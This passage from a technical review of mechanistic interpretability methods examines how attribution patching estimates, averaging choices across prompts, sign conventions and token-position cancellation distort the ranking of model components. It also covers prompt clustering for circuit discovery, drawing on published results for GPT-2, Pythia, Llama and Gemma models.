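Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every component at once. This saves a lot of computation because there are so many components to cover. Kramár and colleagues note in *AtP* that a 70-billion-parameter model has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position on a 1,024-token prompt.

The gradient sums the effects of the direct path and every indirect path. It treats each path as linear, which is less accurate for the indirect paths because they pass through more nonlinear functions. If the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, the total is 0.5. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% changes it to −4.95 and reduces the estimated total to 0.05.

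Overestimating a component's importance does less harm than underestimating it, because researchers usually check the highest-ranked components with exact measurements, which expose overestimates. A component with an estimate near zero never gets this check, even if its true effect of 0.5 is among the largest in the model.

Even when the terms cancel, the gradient gives the correct sum if the eraser responds to $w$ exactly linearly, because it gives each term correctly. An attention head is linear in the content it reads as long as its attention weights and the normalization stay fixed, so heads like the erasers in GELU-4L may add little error to the estimate. A feed-forward block could add more because its neurons are nonlinear.

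Kramár and colleagues tested whether cancellation explained why their method had missed some neurons. They computed a direct-effect ratio, which is the size of a component's direct effect divided by the size of its total effect. In the writer-eraser algebra, this ratio equals $1/(1-c)$. On a prompt about which country Barcelona is in, two of the worst-missed neurons in the language model Pythia-12B had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect.

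The ratio doesn't account for sign, so a value of 5.35 means that the indirect effect offsets either 81% or 119% of the direct effect. For 12.2, the figures are 92% and 108%. The two effects nearly cancel in each case. A later component may have erased what these neurons wrote, but the ratio would be the same if a suppressing head or another later component instead pushed the output the opposite way. A third neuron among the worst misses had no direct effect, so any cancellation that hid its effect must have been between indirect paths.

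### Dropping one layer at a time

The remedy in *AtP* is called GradDrop. It computes the estimate once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. This removes every path that passes through the layer. GradDrop then averages the sizes of the estimates:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left| \hat{I}_{\text{without } \ell} \right|$$

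The divisor is $L - 1$ because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero.

Suppose the writer with an estimated total of 0.05 is in a 32-layer model. Blocking the eraser's layer leaves only the direct effect, so the estimate becomes 5. Blocking any of the 30 uninvolved layers leaves it at 0.05. The average of these 31 estimates is $(5 + 30 \times 0.05)/31 = 0.21$, about four times the original. If nine layers shared the erasing equally and acted independently, the average would still be 0.21.

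The result is meant to move components with large cancelling paths up the ranking so that someone checks them. It doesn't accurately estimate the total effect, which is 0.5, and it would be 0.21 even if the true total were zero. In experiments by Kramár and colleagues, GradDrop reduced the number of missed components or left it unchanged, but it required an extra backward pass per layer. It helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because the components that cancel tend to vary with the prompt.

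### Later corrections to attribution patching

Work from 2026 tries to correct the estimate itself. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor expansion. With $\delta = n' - n$ and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat{I} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta$$

The second derivatives cover the whole network after the component. This matters because the curvature of that part of the network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function and almost uncorrelated with it. For large changes in activation, the method splits the step from $n$ to $n'$ into several smaller ones and corrects each one. The table gives the average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

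| Model and task | Uncorrected | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Mary and John | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mary and John | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, Mary and John | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

The correction works very well in two of these cases. But in Pythia-410M, a single step overshoots and more than doubles the error, and on factual recall, even five steps barely help.

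Zhang and Wang also divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate, and flag a component as unreliable when this ratio exceeds 0.3. The ratio suits near-cancellation, where the estimate is small compared with the error. For the writer above, a correction that recovered the missing 0.45 would give a ratio of 9. On Pythia-410M, the threshold flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components were off by that much.

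They don't separate errors due to cancellation from other errors. Their main example, GPT-2's head 4.11, ranks 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction raises it to 12th. That head belongs to the early part of the Mary and John circuit and works through later heads, so the error probably isn't due to direct and indirect effects cancelling.

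Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt, attribution patching errors have the same sign for many components. They measured a sample of components exactly and shifted all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. In Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when the same computing time was used to check the largest estimates. However, a uniform shift does little to correct a near-zero estimate for a neuron with an unusually large effect.

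Learning a separate correction for each component from earlier prompts should handle such cases better. On factual completion, this method reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79%. But it depends on each component's error being consistent across prompts, and that may not be true here if Kramár and colleagues are right that cancellation varies with the prompt.

### Whether an erased contribution is spurious

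Erasure may be useful to the model, so the writer's +5 is not necessarily an artefact. GPT-2 small has 60 neurons and attention channels combined for every dimension of its residual stream, so removing a vector once later layers have used it frees room for something else. Removal also keeps intermediate results out of the logits, since the unembedding acts on whatever is left in the stream. Without the components that erase its output, a head like 0.2 could raise the logit of "bottom" on every prompt.

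The clearest case of temporary content involves massive activations, which are values at a few tokens that can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest of the residual stream. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them through Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 2 7B, the fourth of 64 blocks writes these values and the 62nd writes nearly equal values of the opposite sign. Between those blocks, the values give the affected tokens an almost constant representation, which attention heads use as a default place to attend. If those vectors project substantially onto a token's output direction, attribution at these positions will show two very large opposing contributions that have no bearing on the next word.

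A mechanism that is useful in a trained model may not have been needed in training. Sun and colleagues suppressed massive activations without making the model worse at predicting text. The general damping by gated neurons may be similar. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan gradually removed the negative part of the activation function from a trained Qwen model, the opposition between adjacent layers disappeared, but the loss rose by 0.165 nats. Small models trained from the start without the negative part had about a third of the damping and no detectable increase in loss, although two training runs can't rule out a small one. Freeing space is also a poor explanation for opposition between adjacent layers because, as Patrawala and colleagues point out, content that the next layer removes is available to only one layer.

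Even where erasure is useful, the correct number for the writer depends on what we want to know. If the question is how much the writer put into the stream along a token's output direction, the answer is +5. If we want to know how the logit would change without the writer, we need its total effect, which also includes whatever other components do with $w$ before the eraser removes it. Calling that part $b$, the total is

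$$(1-c)d + b$$

With $b = 2$, removing the writer lowers the logit by 2.5, which matches neither the direct contribution of 5 nor the remainder of 0.5. To find out whether the writer responded to the prompt's evidence for "bottom", we have to change the prompt and see whether the writer's output changes.

Janiak and colleagues recommend using direct attribution together with activation patching and testing prompts with different correct answers but, as Oskin notes, they offer no corrected version of the metric. Where the subtraction test has identified an eraser, one can take the part of its contribution that depends on the writer, −4.5 in the example, and add it to the writer's contribution instead. The writer then has +0.5, and the eraser keeps only what it would have written without the writer. The logit is unchanged, and the pair's gross contribution falls from 9.5 to 0.5.

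## What averaging over prompts keeps and what it loses

Researchers usually average a component's contribution over many prompts. Positive and negative terms can cancel in this average, but they come from separate runs, so the model never adds them together as it does the terms within a single prediction. If a head adds 2 to a logit difference on one prompt and subtracts 2 on the next, it changes both predictions, although its average contribution is zero. Gao and Gao saw a similar pattern when they reordered their examples, with large changes on individual prompts and none on average.

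Write $\kappa_i$ for a component's direct contribution on prompt $i$ of $n$. Three summaries are common, the signed mean, the mean absolute contribution and the root mean square:

$$\bar\kappa = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \kappa_i, \qquad \overline{|\kappa|} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |\kappa_i|, \qquad \kappa_{\text{rms}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \kappa_i^2}$$

By the triangle inequality, the size of the mean never exceeds the mean size, so $|\bar\kappa| \le \overline{|\kappa|}$. The two are equal only if no two prompts give contributions of opposite sign. The root mean square is related to the variance $s^2$, the average squared distance from the signed mean. Expanding the square gives

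$$s^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\kappa_i - \bar\kappa)^2 = \kappa_{\text{rms}}^2 - \bar\kappa^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \kappa_{\text{rms}}^2 = \bar\kappa^2 + s^2$$

The mean square therefore splits into a part that is the same on every prompt and a part that varies. If $\sigma$ is the same on every prompt, measuring contributions from the component's average output instead of from zero leaves only the varying part.

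### Five components and their rankings

The table shows five invented components over 100 prompts.

| Component | Contributions | Signed mean | Mean absolute contribution | Root mean square | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.4 on every prompt | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B | +2 on 50, −2 on 50 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| C | +5 on 4, 0 on 96 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| D | +1 on 70, −1 on 30 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
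| E | Normal noise around zero | about 0 | about 0.4 | about 0.5 | 0.5 |

A and D rank equal by signed mean, although D pushes against the target on 30 prompts and A never does. B ranks at the bottom with the noise, although it moves every prediction five times as far as A does.

Some real heads change sign, as B and D do. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes heads in a sudoku model that lower the logits of digits already present in part of the grid and raise those of digits still missing.

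Component C also has a low mean, 0.2, because it makes large contributions on four prompts and none on the other 96. On each of those four, it multiplies the odds by about 148 ($e^5$), which could easily decide the answer. The mean absolute contribution detects B and separates D from A, but it ranks C last and doesn't distinguish A from the noise in E. The root mean square ranks C equal to D because squaring gives large values more weight, but it ranks E above A.

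Higher powers give even more weight to rare, large contributions. If we average fourth powers and take the fourth root, C scores 2.2 and overtakes B. The choice of summary matters even when the prompts are rephrasings of a single fact, because a component may respond to only some of the phrasings. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) released a tool that pools scores over such rephrasings, but they didn't evaluate it.

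The signed mean measures how much of the average logit difference a component supplies. The mean absolute contribution measures how far a component typically moves the target on one prompt, in either direction. The standard deviation measures how much the contribution varies across prompts. Only the signed mean adds up across components. For example, if two heads write +2 and −2 on every prompt, their mean absolute contributions sum to 4, although together they contribute nothing.

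Recent work uses both signed and absolute averages. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) averages signed importance scores over arithmetic problems and keeps the top 1% of neurons. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) compares layers and heads by their mean absolute direct contributions.

### How dropping the sign turns noise into importance

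A language model computes the same logits each time it reads the same prompt, so "noise" here means variation with details that are irrelevant to the task, such as which object John gives away. This variation averages out when we keep the sign of each contribution. The signed mean of E's contributions is typically about 0.05 in magnitude over 100 prompts and 0.005 over 10,000, but the mean of their absolute values stays at about 0.4 however many prompts we add.

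This matters because models have many components. If 10,000 components behaved like E, about half of them would rank above A by mean absolute contribution, even though only A consistently supports the target.

The signed mean has a milder version of the problem. Over 100 prompts, the largest of 10,000 noisy means would be about 0.19, nearly as large as C's. Using more prompts fixes this. Over 10,000 prompts, the largest would be about 0.02.

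Applying the cancellation ratio across prompts doesn't separate B from E either. The ratio is 1 for B and typically about 0.9 for E over 100 prompts, and E's ratio approaches 1 as the number of prompts grows. B and E differ in whether something in the prompt predicts the sign, which we can only find out by grouping the prompts.

### Which answer counts as positive

Some sign changes come from the way we define the target. On a set of yes-or-no questions, we can measure the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" on every prompt, or the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. Suppose a head always adds $b$ to the logit of "yes" relative to "no", and "yes" is right on a fraction $p$ of the prompts. Its average contribution to the right answer's lead is

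$$pb - (1-p)b = (2p-1)\,b$$

If "yes" is right half the time, the average is zero. With $b = 2$, this head has the same contributions as component B. With $b = 1$ and $p = 0.7$, it has the same contributions as D. Either component could therefore be a head that does the same thing on every prompt, with all the sign flips coming from the metric.

The reverse can happen too. A head that always adds 0.4 to the right answer's logit looks like A when we measure right minus wrong. When we measure "yes" minus "no", the same head contributes +0.4 if the right answer is "yes" and −0.4 if it is "no", so its average is zero on a set with equal numbers of each.

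Measuring both ways separates these cases. Let $y_i$ be +1 when "yes" is right and −1 when "no" is right, and suppose a head combines a fixed preference $b$ for "yes" with support $c$ for the right answer. Its contributions to the two targets are

$$\text{yes minus no: } b + c\,y_i \qquad\qquad \text{right minus wrong: } c + b\,y_i$$

On a balanced set, $y_i$ averages to zero, so the first signed mean is $b$ and the second is $c$. The mean absolute contribution is the same for both targets, because reversing a subtraction changes only the sign. It equals the larger of $|b|$ and $|c|$, so we can't tell from it whether the head pushes toward "yes" or toward the right answer.

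The same thing can happen with names. The Mary and John prompts in *AtP* use six names in every possible assignment, which gives 120 pairs of prompts. Each name is the right answer on 20 of them and the repeated, wrong name on another 20. A head that always raised the logit of "Sarah" by 1 would contribute +1 to the logit difference on 20 prompts, −1 on 20 and 0 on the other 80. Its signed mean would be zero and its mean absolute contribution 0.33.

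With a fixed orientation, a useful component may need to change sign. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* studies small transformers that distinguish elliptic curves of rank 0 from curves of rank 1, and measures contributions along a fixed difference between output directions. A component that helps to distinguish the classes must contribute differently to each, and on a balanced set its signed mean would show only its overall preference for one class, so averaging absolute values is sensible here. Across 50 models, the second layer's MLP had a mean absolute contribution 3.2 times that of the first layer's MLP and 7.5 times that of an individual head. But a constant preference for one class would also raise this mean, and using the standard deviation instead would remove that effect.

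A third option is to count whatever the model wrote as positive. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) studies mathematical errors in which a model writes a plus instead of a minus, or the reverse, and measures how much each component contributes to the written sign's lead over the other sign. A positive contribution pushes towards the wrong sign on these errors, but it would push towards the right one on correct answers. A positive mean therefore shows that a component supported the model's choice, but whether that support was harmful depends on which prompts the researchers selected.

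This orientation also introduces a small bias. If the model always writes the sign with the higher logit, the total is positive on every prompt, so even a component of pure noise has a slightly positive average. A rough calculation with independent, normally distributed terms gives a component like E a mean of about 0.03 if the average lead is 5 logits. Adding more prompts wouldn't remove this bias, because it comes from orienting each prompt toward the sign with the higher logit.

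### How often effects change sign between prompts

Most of the evidence on sign changes comes from ablation effects, not direct contributions. The two can differ because ablation effects include indirect paths, and because resample ablation gives no effect for a head that always writes the same vector.

*AtP* applies the cancellation ratio to a component's ablation effects across prompt pairs. It plots the ratio for Pythia models of several sizes on the Mary and John task and reports that effects often cancel, so it averages the absolute values of its estimates instead of taking the absolute value of their average. It does not fully test how much this choice changes the results. The choice follows *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023), which estimates the effect of each edge, a connection through which one component reads another's output.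 That paper takes the absolute value for each prompt pair, averages over pairs and keeps the highest-scoring edges.

Averaging the absolute values of a component's estimated effects protects against missing the component when errors make those effects cancel. Suppose its true effect is +1.2 on half the prompts and −0.8 on the rest, for a mean of 0.2. If the estimates overstate the negative effects by half, putting them at −1.2, the estimated mean is zero and the component drops out of a ranking by mean. Its mean absolute estimate is 1.2, so someone ranking by that measure will still check it.

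But this doesn't guarantee that a component like B is kept. *AtP* defines importance as the absolute value of the average signed effect. If B's contributions were ablation effects, B would score 2 in the initial ranking and zero under that definition. An exact check of the average would discard B again, unless someone looked at the prompts separately first.

Absolute values don't help with components like C either. *AtP* reports a few components that respond only to a particular name or object. One of its test sets pairs ten objects that take "a" with ten that take "an", giving 100 prompt pairs. If a neuron matters for only one of the objects that take "a", averaging divides its effect by ten, whether or not we take absolute values first.

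Taking absolute values also makes errors in the estimates look like importance. On a Python documentation completion task, Syed and colleagues compared attribution patching estimates with exact effects and found an $R^2$ of only 0.27. If an edge had no effect but its estimates were off by 0.4 in either direction, it would score 0.4, the same as an edge whose effect is always 0.4.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much effects vary between prompts in GPT-2 small. For exact effects, the standard deviation was often about half the mean. If these effects are normally distributed, they have the opposite sign to their mean on about 2% of prompts, and the mean absolute effect is less than 1% larger than the size of the signed mean, so it hardly matters which of the two is reported. For gradient-based estimates, the standard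 deviation often exceeded the mean. Where the two are equal, the same assumption gives opposite signs on about 16% of prompts and a mean absolute effect 17% larger than the size of the signed mean. Much of the apparent sign-flipping in estimated effects may therefore come from the approximation.

The choice of average can still change which edges researchers select. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues selected edges for the Mary and John task using either the sum or the median of the scores. The sum gave seven edges and the median six, and their overlap score implies that only two edges were in both sets. On subject-verb agreement, all 21 edges selected by the median were among the 25 selected by the sum. The Mary and John result is weak evidence about the model's mechanism, though, because neither set of edges was a good explanation, and each disagreed with the full model on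 69% of prompts.

### Whether to discard components with unstable signs

One way to handle sign changes is to keep only the edges whose average score has a reliable sign. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, resampled the prompts ten times and recomputed every edge's average score. In GPT-2 on the Mary and John task, 9.1% of edges had a positive average in some samples and a negative one in others, compared with 6.5% in a small Qwen2.5 model on multiple-choice questions.

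These percentages don't count every edge whose effect changes sign between prompts, because an edge like D can oppose the target on 30% of prompts and still have a reliably positive average. With an ordinary 95% confidence interval over the 100 prompts in the table, we would keep A and D, barely keep C, and discard B along with most components like E. The filter removes noise, but it can also remove a large effect that depends on the prompt.

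Nikankin and colleagues also use an interval that is too narrow. They divide the spread between resampled averages by $\sqrt{10}$, but that spread already estimates the standard error. Their interval is therefore about a third of the usual width and filters out less noise.

They tested the filter with two scores based on faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that remains when only the selected edges are active. The support score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against the number of edges, so it is higher when the selected edges favour the right answer. The distance score is the area between that curve and 1, so a lower score means the selected edges behave more like the full model. They ranked edges by signed score for support and by absolute score for distance.

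| Model and task | Support, all edges | Support, stable edges | Distance, all edges | Distance, stable edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Mary and John | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Mary and John | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Mary and John | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.140 | 0.326 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.82 | 1.91 | 0.123 | 0.091 |
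| Gemma-2-2B, science questions | 1.92 | 1.98 | 0.042 | 0.049 |

On these validation prompts, filtering improves support in all six cases but makes the distance worse in four. This fits the idea that edges with unstable signs do little for average performance but still affect what the model does. The result doesn't prove that idea, because the filter also removes edges whose averages are merely small. The gains in support are also fragile, since support improved in only four of the six cases on the test prompts, where the researchers combined the filter with a different way of selecting edges.

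In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) suggest that the filter may help by suppressing components with strong but inconsistent effects. They call for comparisons on more specific sets of prompts to find out when the filter works. Arad and Belinkov also worked on the filter.

### Cancellation across token positions

A component's effects at different token positions can also cancel when we add them up. Ablating a head at an earlier position can raise the right answer's logit, while ablating it at another position lowers it. Direct contributions to a single prediction don't have this problem, because a component contributes directly only from the position where the model makes the prediction.

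Suppose a component has effects of +3 and −2 at two positions on one prompt, and −3 and +1 on another. We can take the absolute value at three different stages:

| Order of operations | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add positions, average prompts, take absolute value | $\lvert(1 - 2)/2\rvert$ | 0.5 |
| Add positions, take absolute values, average prompts | $(1 + 2)/2$ | 1.5 |
| Take absolute values, add positions, average prompts | $(5 + 4)/2$ | 4.5 |

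Effects can cancel if we sum them before taking absolute values, but not if we sum them afterward. If we want to know what happens when we ablate the component everywhere in a prompt, it is reasonable to add the effects across positions first, because they combine in the same run (though not always by simple addition). If we want to find the positions where the component matters, we need to keep the effects at each position separate. Effects on different prompts never combine in the model, so any cancellation between prompts comes from the averaging.

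In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured how much the order matters for edges in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. They compared the last two orders in the table, so neither ranking was affected by cancellation between prompts. As a control, they compared rankings that used the same order on different subsets of the data.

| Edges compared | Edges that differ | Control | Rank correlation | Control |
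|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 0.760 | 0.985 |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 0.831 | 0.991 |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 0.877 | 0.992 |

About one in six of the highest-ranked edges changes with the order, over four times as many as in the control. This is good evidence that cancellation across positions affects the ranking, but it doesn't show which ranking is better. One problem with adding absolute values is that an edge with small effects at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position. When Haklay and colleagues used each edge's largest absolute effect instead of the sum, 17.5% of the top 1% changed.

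They then selected edges separately at each position. The resulting circuits, sets of edges meant to reproduce the model's behaviour on a task, matched the full model's predictions with far fewer edges than circuits that ignored position. On a task about completing years, the difference was orders of magnitude. Cancellation explains only part of this difference, because a circuit that ignores position has to include an edge at every position or none, so it needs more edges even if no effects cancel.

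Their method also allows cancellation between prompts. It separates the positions, then averages each edge's signed scores over prompts, so an edge like B would still score zero.

Cancellation across positions can be small. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured it in five Pythia models on a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the text. Adding signed scores over positions cancelled only 7% to 13% of the total absolute score. But this task leaves little room for cancellation, because the original and altered prompts differ at only five positions, and 64% to 74% of the total score is at the position where the model makes its prediction. A small overall loss is also compatible with the result of Haklay and colleagues, because cancellation concentrated in a few edges can change those edges' ranks without removing much of the total.

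A method can add up effects over positions for readability and still keep the detail. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces how features influence one another in diffusion models, first builds its graph with every position separate. It then sums the signed effects over positions, which makes the graph about 12 times smaller for image targets and 6 times smaller for text, and keeps a map of where each feature was active. The sums preserve each feature's total effect on the target, but a feature that raises the target at one position and lowers it at another still gets a small value in the condensed graph, so readers have to check the separate positions to find it.

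## Components whose role depends on the prompt, and how to find them

When a head raises a token's logit on some prompts and lowers it on others, it may be following a single rule whose result depends on the prompt. The model may instead handle different kinds of prompt with different mechanisms, and the head may belong to more than one of them. The variation may also be noise. The usual averages can be the same in all of these cases, so we have to look at individual prompts to tell them apart.

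### One rule with two signs

The clearest example of a single rule comes from sudoku, where every row, column and 3×3 box must contain each digit once. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* studies an eight-layer transformer that reads a puzzle's clues and fills in the grid one placement at a time. It has 729 placement tokens, one for each digit in each cell, and solves 97.5% of new puzzles.

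Some heads in the middle layers attend mainly to one region of the grid, such as a box or a group of three columns. The researchers computed these heads' direct contributions just after the last clue and split the puzzles by whether a given digit already appeared in a given column. The head that attends to that column lowered the logits for placing the digit anywhere in it if the digit was already there, and raised them if it wasn't. Both effects follow from the rule that a digit can appear only once in a column.

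Suppose such a head contributes $-a$ when the digit is present and $+b$ when it is absent, and the digit is present in a fraction $p$ of the puzzles. Its signed mean is

$$\bar\kappa = (1-p)\,b - p\,a$$

which is zero when $p = b/(a+b)$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the contributions cancel if the digit is present in a third of the puzzles. The mean is positive for puzzles with fewer clues and negative for puzzles with more, although the head does the same thing in all of them.

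The researchers also replaced three heads' outputs with their averages over 1,280 puzzles. They measured how much this raised the logits of illegal placements, which repeat a digit already in the same row, column or box.

| Head | Region it reads | Change for illegal placements there | Change in a comparison region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 6 | Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Layer 5, head 8 | Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
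| Layer 6, head 3 | Middle box | +0.94 | −0.11 |

The ablation's effects are specific to each head's own region, which is good evidence that the heads help to enforce the rule there. But the evidence that a head makes both positive and negative contributions comes from the direct contributions, not the ablation. A head that raised a digit's logit when the digit was absent from its region, and wrote nothing when it was present, would have a positive average. Replacing the head's output with that average would also raise the logits of illegal placements.

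### Grouping prompts by a named feature

The researchers found this rule by choosing a feature in advance, the presence of a digit, and comparing contributions with and without it. We can measure how much such a feature explains by splitting the variance. If group $g$ contains a fraction $w_g$ of the prompts and has an average contribution $\bar\kappa_g$, the share of the variance that lies between groups is

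$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_g w_g\,(\bar\kappa_g - \bar\kappa)^2}{s^2}$$

The share is 1 if the contribution is constant within every group. Component B from the previous section, which contributed +2 on half the prompts and −2 on the rest, would have a share of 1 if we grouped the prompts by whatever determines the sign. If a component's contribution is pure noise, dividing 100 prompts into two groups at random gives an average share of about 0.01.

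The same approach can find components that are active only in rare circumstances. In the sudoku model, the researchers paired every cell with every last-layer neuron and averaged the neuron's activation for each number of digits still possible in that cell. Almost all of the roughly 280,000 pairings showed no particular response to a single remaining digit. However, 91 neurons, which together covered all 81 cells, stood out clearly because each became active when a particular cell had only one possible digit left.

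A search over so many pairings will find some matches by chance, so the researchers tested the neurons by ablation. They took 1,000 boards that had two cells with one possible digit each, and ablated only the neurons for the cell that the model was about to fill. The logit for the correct placement in that cell fell by 11.4, while the logit for the correct placement in the other cell rose by 0.7.

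This method only finds conditions that someone has thought of. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* describes a way to search without naming the condition. It predicts a head's output from averages, for instance over every occurrence of a particular token in a corpus, and measures how far the actual output departs from the prediction. Heads with large departures include many that earlier work had linked to learning from examples in the prompt. The departure can come from unusual attention or from unusual content at the positions the head reads. A large departure shows that the head's output depends on the context, but doesn't identify which feature of the context matters.

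### Looking at the whole distribution

A histogram of a component's contributions across prompts is a quick first check. A head that follows one rule but contributes positively on some prompts and negatively on others may produce two peaks, and a component that matters only on a few prompts will produce a spike at zero with a few values far away.

A component's contributions can depend on a condition in the prompt even when their histogram has a single peak. Suppose half the contributions are normally distributed around $-m$ and half around $+m$, with the same standard deviation in each group. The combined distribution has two peaks only if $m$ is larger than that standard deviation. With averages of −0.5 and +0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6 within each group, the histogram has one peak, although the condition accounts for 41% of the variance. Two peaks don't identify the condition, and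 they could come from a single rule or from two mechanisms.

### Clustering prompts by their attributions

If we don't know which feature to use, we can group the prompts by which parts of the model matter for them. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, do this before looking for circuits. Their method has five steps:

1. Estimate the effect of every edge on every prompt, using gradients.
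2. For each prompt, find the smallest set of edges that holds 99% of the total absolute score, and record only whether each edge is in the set.
3. Compress each prompt's record, which can cover about a million edges in an 8-billion-parameter model, to 20 numbers.
4. Sort the prompts into clusters of similar records. A statistical criterion chooses the number of clusters, or the researchers set it to the number of known kinds of prompt.
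5. Run an ordinary circuit discovery method on each cluster separately.

They first show why one circuit for a whole dataset can mislead. They looked for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on addition problems, prompts that ask which object is in which box, and an equal mixture of the two. The table gives each circuit's faithfulness (the share of the full model's performance it keeps).

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
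|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither task's circuit works on the other task, but the mixture's circuit works on both. Of its edges, 98% also appear in at least one of the other two circuits, so it seems to combine two mechanisms. Someone who looked only at its high faithfulness could easily mistake it for a single mechanism.

Clustering separated the tasks perfectly in all three mixtures that Rai and colleagues tested. In GPT-2 small, they mixed Mary and John prompts with sequences where the model has to continue a repeated pattern. The method produced seven clusters, each containing prompts from only one task. Circuits from the pattern clusters had high faithfulness on individual pattern prompts and close to zero faithfulness on almost all Mary and John prompts, and circuits from the Mary and John clusters showed the reverse.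 When the researchers split the same data at random, every circuit was about equally faithful on both tasks.

The results within a single task are weaker. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as Mary and John sentences with two or three people. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the other variant. Both circuits worked on both variants in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

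These seven pairs are the best evidence for different mechanisms within a task, and the clusters mostly separated their variants. But when the researchers compared faithfulness prompt by prompt, circuits from the clusters showed a clear boundary between the variants in only four of the seven pairs and a weaker one in another. Circuits from random groups showed a boundary in two. With so few pairs, the difference between five and two could easily be chance. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters weren't consistently better than random groups. Rai and colleagues reasonably treat the clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms, to be tested in other ways.

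The method is also poorly suited to finding one rule with two signs. The second step discards the sign of every score, so an edge that strongly raises the answer's logit on some prompts and strongly lowers it on others is recorded the same way on both. If the records for the other edges also match, both kinds of prompt end up in the same cluster. The circuit discovery step then averages signed scores within the cluster, so the edge's positive and negative effects cancel. Keeping the signs in the second step might help, but Rai and colleagues don't report trying it.

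### Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

Any two mechanisms can be described as one rule with an "if" in it, so whether they count as one mechanism or two depends partly on the description. It is more practical to ask whether the components that matter on one kind of prompt can do the same job on another. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this on their copying task by varying how common the words were. They drew the words from one of four frequency bands or from all four together, which gave five conditions. For each condition, they extracted three circuits in each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75.

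In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from different word-frequency bands shared on average 37% of the edges that either contained. Two circuits from the same band, extracted from different samples of words, shared only 39%. Most of the difference between circuits therefore came from repeating the extraction, and very little from word frequency, so the low overlap between bands is weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words differently.

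To test whether the remaining difference mattered, they started from the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges found in only one. If those extra edges did something specific to rare words, they should improve accuracy on rare words much more than on common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues define transfer efficiency as

$$\text{TE} = \frac{\text{average gain in accuracy on the other conditions}}{\text{gain in accuracy on the condition where the edges were found}}$$

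In Pythia-1.4B, the extra edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own condition and by 0.733 on the others, so the efficiency was 97%. It was 81% in the smallest model and at least 93% in the rest. Another experiment replaced the residual vector at the last position with one from a prompt in a different band. In every model but the smallest, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

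A test that never finds a difference would give the same results, so the researchers also trained small transformers to use two known mechanisms, copying from the prompt after one cue token and answering from a memorized table after another. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recalling the table depended on MLPs.

| Comparison | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Transfer efficiency |
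|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency, Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Word frequency, Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Two trained mechanisms | 0.79 | 0.21 | −0.06 |

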